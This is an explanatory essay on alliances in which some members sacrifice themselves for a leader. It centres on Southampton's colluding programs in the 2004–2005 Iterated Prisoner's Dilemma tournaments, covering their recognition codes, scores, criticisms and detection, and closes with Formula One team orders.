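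Similar models may coordinate better once they are on the same side. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams of three models with teams made up of a single model. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than their members averaged in single-model teams, although most did better on the basic tasks. A model choosing an ally may therefore have to choose between a partner that is easier to work with and one that has different strengths.

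## Allies who sacrifice themselves so that one of them wins

A player who can't win has little reason to help an ally unless she expects something in return. But a group of allies may care only that one of them comes first, however badly the others do. If the rules rank players separately, such a group may do best when most of its members lose on purpose.

The best-known example comes from tournaments between computer programs in 2004 and 2005, where researchers from the University of Southampton entered programs that recognised one another and fed points to a leader. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how the programs worked. It calls the group a team, but the group was an alliance because the rules didn't let its members win together.

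### What a sacrificed member is worth

The tournaments repeated two famous ones run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each program plays the prisoner's dilemma for 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, without being given the game's length. The program with the most points wins. As in the first section, each program gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

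Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. In the new tournaments, unlike Axelrod's, researchers could enter more than one program.

A Southampton group had one leader and several ordinary members. After the opening moves, which served to identify them, they played as follows:

- A member always cooperated with the leader, and the leader always defected against it.
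- Two members always cooperated with each other.
- A member always defected against any other program.
- The leader played tit-for-tat against any other program.

Not counting the opening moves, the leader gets 5 × 200 = 1,000 points from a member, compared with 600 from mutual cooperation. A rival gets at most 200 from a member, by defecting in every round. Each member therefore puts the leader at least 800 points ahead of a rival. Half of these 800 points come from the member letting the leader exploit it, and half from the member refusing to cooperate with the rival.

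Suppose a leader and four members enter a tournament with 18 rivals that all play tit-for-tat. The approximate totals are:

| Program | From the 18 rivals | From the leader | From the four members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10,800 | 600 | 4,000 | 15,400 |
| Each member | 3,600 | 0 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Each rival | 10,800 | 600 | 800 | 12,200 |

The leader wins easily, although it plays exactly like the rivals against everyone outside the group. But the five programs average only 7,880 points. If they had all played tit-for-tat, every program in the tournament would have scored 13,800.

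The group needs a leader unless it is very large. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich consider a group of m equal members in a field of n programs. Members cooperate with one another and defect against outsiders, who cooperate among themselves. Each member gets 3m + (n − m) points per round and each outsider gets 3(n − m) + m, so members do better than outsiders only if the group makes up more than half of the field.

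With a leader, a small group is enough even if the leader's own strategy is mediocre. If the leader averages B points per round against outsiders and the best outsider averages A, the leader wins when

m > n(A − B)/(4 + A − B),

where m is now the number of members who sacrifice themselves. In Rogers and colleagues' trials without noise or a group, tit-for-tat averaged 2.65 points and the best program 2.89. By this formula, a tit-for-tat leader would need members amounting to only about 6% of the field.

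### Recognising a teammate

The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, whatever its opponent did. The leader and the ordinary members used different sequences, and every program in the group could recognize both.

A short sequence is easy to produce by accident. If it has L moves, there are 2^L possible sequences, two of which belong to the group. Averaged over all possible choices of the two sequences, the probability of correctly identifying an outsider is

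P_d = 1 − 2/2^L.

A long sequence uses up rounds that the leader could have spent exploiting the member. In Rogers and colleagues' experiments, the best length was about seven moves, whatever the size of the group or the field.

Some of the tournaments also had noise, which turned about one move in ten into its opposite. Two members then recognise each other only if both complete their sequences without an error. If γ is the probability that a move goes wrong, this happens with probability

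P_r = (1 − γ)^(2L).

With seven moves and γ = 0.1, two members have only a 23% chance of recognising each other. Three moves worked best in noisy games, but two members still recognised each other only 53% of the time, and they mistook a quarter of outsiders for members.

Engineers face the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line, and they solve it with error-correcting codes. These add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can still work out what it said if a few symbols change on the way. The simplest method is to send each symbol three times and let the majority decide. Rogers and colleagues tried more efficient codes:

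| Opening sequence | Moves | Errors it can correct | Outsiders identified | Teammates recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | None | 75% | 53% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 72% |
| Two Hamming codes in a row | 14 | 1 in each half | 99% | 53% |
| BCH code | 15 | 3 | 94% | 89% |

The BCH code gave the best results even though it was the longest. When a group of five used it, the leader scored 22% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same tournament, compared with 14% more when the group used three uncorrected moves.

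An outsider may also imitate the recognition signal and exploit the members. In the competition versions, each program kept checking that its supposed teammate behaved as expected. An outsider could still profit by copying the leader's sequence, but it met each member only once, so it had little chance to learn the sequence.

### Why noise helped the group

Rogers and colleagues tested groups of two to five programs, including the leader, against 18 rivals that ranged from random players to some of the strongest known strategies. The results below are for the BCH code with one move in ten going wrong. Scores are averages per round over 1,000 tournaments, and win rates come from 500.

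| Size of group | Leader's score | Best rival's score | Group's average score | Tournaments won by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.347 | 2.282 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.298 | 2.306 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.256 | 2.330 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.218 | 2.349 | 96% |

Without noise, the groups won 0%, 36%, 83% and 90% of tournaments. The smaller groups did much better with noise, even though it made recognition harder.

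This is because noise hurts programs that rely on retaliation. When two tit-for-tat programs meet, one accidental defection starts a chain of revenge, and their scores soon approach those of random play, about 450 points each over 200 rounds. Two members who recognise each other ignore accidents and keep cooperating. They can expect 578 points each, because

200 × (0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1) = 578.

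Noise also makes the sacrifice smaller, because the leader sometimes cooperates by accident. This gives a member about 82 points, while the leader still gets about 882. In the groups of four and five, every ordinary member finished ahead of every rival, so the members weren't really sacrificing their own scores in these experiments. However, none of the 18 rivals belonged to another group.

### The tournaments of 2004 and 2005

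Southampton used the method on a large scale in 2004, when there was no limit on entries. It entered four groups of 28 programs, each using the Hamming code. According to Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival programs, the field had 223 programs, so Southampton's 112 were just over half. In the league without noise, Southampton took the top three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside Southampton, which cooperated until its opponent first defected and never cooperated again, scored 100,611. A Southampton leader also won the league with noise.

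The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described the entry as a way for computer agents to collude.

The idea dates back to at least 1988, when Slany entered a group called CosaNostra in a tournament. In 1993, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu described "master" and "slave" programs for a version of the game that players could leave early. The slaves defected for the first 50 rounds and then always cooperated. The defections drove most opponents away, and only the master was programmed to wait for the cooperation.

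In CosaNostra, a Godfather program exploited Hitman programs. They identified each other repeatedly, not just at the start. At each check, the Godfather cooperated once while the Hitman defected, and the Godfather's next two moves encoded when the next check would happen. An outsider that passed one check by luck would probably fail a later one.

In 2004, Slany and Kienreich also submitted an "emperor" with over 11,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one. The pair calculated that 100 more helpers would have raised the Godfather from sixth place to first.

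Other researchers responded to Southampton's victory by entering groups of their own. In 2005, each institution could enter up to 20 programs, and a separate league allowed only one program per entrant.

| 2005 league | Programs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 192 | Slany and Kienreich's Godfather |
| Noise | 165 | Southampton's leader |
| No noise, one entry each | 50 | APavlov, an individual program |

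In the noisy league, Southampton's leader came first with an average of 433.8 points per game, and the leader of another group came second with 414.1, according to Au and Nau's *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006). Their own program, DBSz, which they designed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, came third with 408.0.

They also report how often each leader and its members cooperated or defected against each other. By these figures, Southampton's leader got about 750 points per game with a member, and the leader in second place got about 610. The Godfather got only about 270, hardly more than a program gets when both sides keep defecting. Slany and Kienreich had not designed their signals for noise, so this difference is good evidence that Southampton's error correction worked.

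The members did worse than in Southampton's experiments. With three groups competing, they lost points by helping their leader win. The group's 20 programs averaged 379.9, which means the 19 ordinary members averaged about 377, compared with 388.2 for tit-for-tat.

### Whether the members have any reason to help

The blog post *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) objects that a sacrificed program has no incentive to take part. A program could use the group's signals to gain the other members' cooperation, defect against the leader, and play tit-for-tat against outsiders. In the example with 18 rivals, one traitor would score about 13,400 points, while a loyal member scores 6,000. If higher-scoring programs spread, traitors would replace loyal members and the leader would have nobody left to exploit.

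This couldn't happen in the tournament because the programs had no interests of their own. Their authors wanted one entry to win and didn't care how the rest scored. Like a team with one shared payoff, the alliance was stable because its members served a common interest, but that interest came from the authors rather than the tournament's rules.

Commenters on Bertram's (2004) blog post *Iterated PD* raised two further objections. John Quiggin pointed out that the group "won" only because the tournament rewarded the top places instead of the average score. Patri Friedman objected that extra entries were free, whereas real groups must spend resources on the people they sacrifice. Another commenter thought the comparison with real life was fair, since soldiers and religious martyrs also give up their lives for a group.

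Friedman's objection limits what we can learn about such cases from the tournament. A state has to recruit and equip its soldiers and give them some reason to obey, while a programmer can just copy a loyal member.

### Changing the format

Rogers and colleagues responded to criticism of the tournament format by testing three alternatives that other researchers had proposed to weaken such groups. All three repeat the tournament and tend to remove low-scoring programs, so a leader should lose its helpers.

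- *Ecological.* Programs with high scores get more copies in the next tournament, until one program has taken over the whole field.
- *Remove the worst overall.* The program with the lowest total so far drops out after each tournament.
- *Remove the worst each time.* The program with the lowest score in the latest tournament drops out.

The table shows how often the group won with noise.

| Format | Group of 2 | Group of 3 | Group of 4 | Group of 5 |
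|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tournament | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove the worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the worst each time | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Removing the program that did worst overall made the group stronger, because the group's members scored well and weak rivals dropped out first. Removing the program that did worst in each tournament considerably reduced the success of larger groups, although Rogers and colleagues attribute this to luck in single tournaments. Even then, the next most successful program won only 20% of the time against a group of five.

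These results answer the criticism only for noisy games against the 18 test programs. Rogers and colleagues accept that the alternative formats weaken groups when there is no noise. Elimination might also have worked better in the actual 2005 noisy league, where the ordinary members scored less than tit-for-tat.

In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (2006), Au, the designer of DBSz, recalculated the 2005 scores after removing an equal number of helpers from each of the three groups. On average, DBSz took first place once at least nine of each group's 19 helpers were removed. A limit of about ten programs per entrant would therefore have changed the winner if everyone had otherwise entered the same programs.

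But limits are easy to evade. Slany and Kienreich entered some of their programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the email. The organisers apparently didn't notice, and one of these programs came fifth in the 2005 noise-free league.

Scoring each entrant by the average of all its programs removes the reason for sacrifice. In a round without noise, a leader and a member get 5 points between them when one exploits the other, but 6 when both cooperate. In the 2005 noisy league, Southampton's average of 379.9 was well below DBSz's 408.0. It would be fairer to average Au's 20 entries too, but Southampton would still have lost, since the 18 that finished in the top 25 averaged about 398. However, averaging doesn't stop a group from refusing to cooperate with outsiders, and it depends on knowing who entered which program.

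In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that Southampton's method fails when programs reproduce according to their scores, because the helpers soon die out. They designed a group that replaces its lost helpers. Every new program starts as a leader and has a 70% chance of becoming a helper in each generation.

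In the simulations, programs occupied a 200-by-200 grid and played only their neighbours. The most successful program in each neighbourhood then took over the site in the middle. Starting with 20% of the sites, the new group displaced each of six other strategies within 200 generations. Copies of a successful leader could become helpers themselves, so sacrifice survived by benefiting programs of the same kind. Evolutionary scoring removes groups only if they can't replace their helpers.

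### Detecting collusion

Organisers could instead ban collusion, but then they have to recognise it. After the 2005 league with one entry per participant, Slany and Kienreich suspected that two bottom-ranked programs had been feeding points to the winner, APavlov. But the same two programs also gave points to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, without any agreement to do so. APavlov and Slany and Kienreich's entry both tried to repair broken cooperation, and the two weaker programs seem to have responded by cooperating unconditionally. Slany and Kienreich therefore concluded that there had probably been no collusion.

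They also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs will ever show a certain pattern of exploitation. This matters less in a tournament, because an organiser can run both programs for 200 rounds. It is harder to tell from their moves whether anyone had planned the exploitation.

### Team orders in Formula One

Formula One motor racing has the same conflict between individual and team results. Each team enters two cars, and the sport awards one championship to drivers and another to teams. At the 2002 Austrian Grand Prix, Ferrari ordered Rubens Barrichello, who was leading, to let his teammate Michael Schumacher win. Barrichello slowed down just before the finish.

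A win was then worth 10 points and second place 6, so the order moved 4 points from Barrichello to Schumacher in the drivers' championship. Ferrari got 16 points in the team championship either way. Unlike a Southampton program, Barrichello had his own career to consider, but his employer could give him instructions.

After the 2002 season, Formula One's governing body, the FIA, banned team orders that interfered with a race result. Teams could still give disguised orders. At the 2010 German Grand Prix, Ferrari told Felipe Massa over the radio that his teammate Fernando Alonso was faster than him, and Massa let Alonso past. The stewards fined Ferrari $100,000, but the result stood, and the FIA dropped the ban for the 2011 season.
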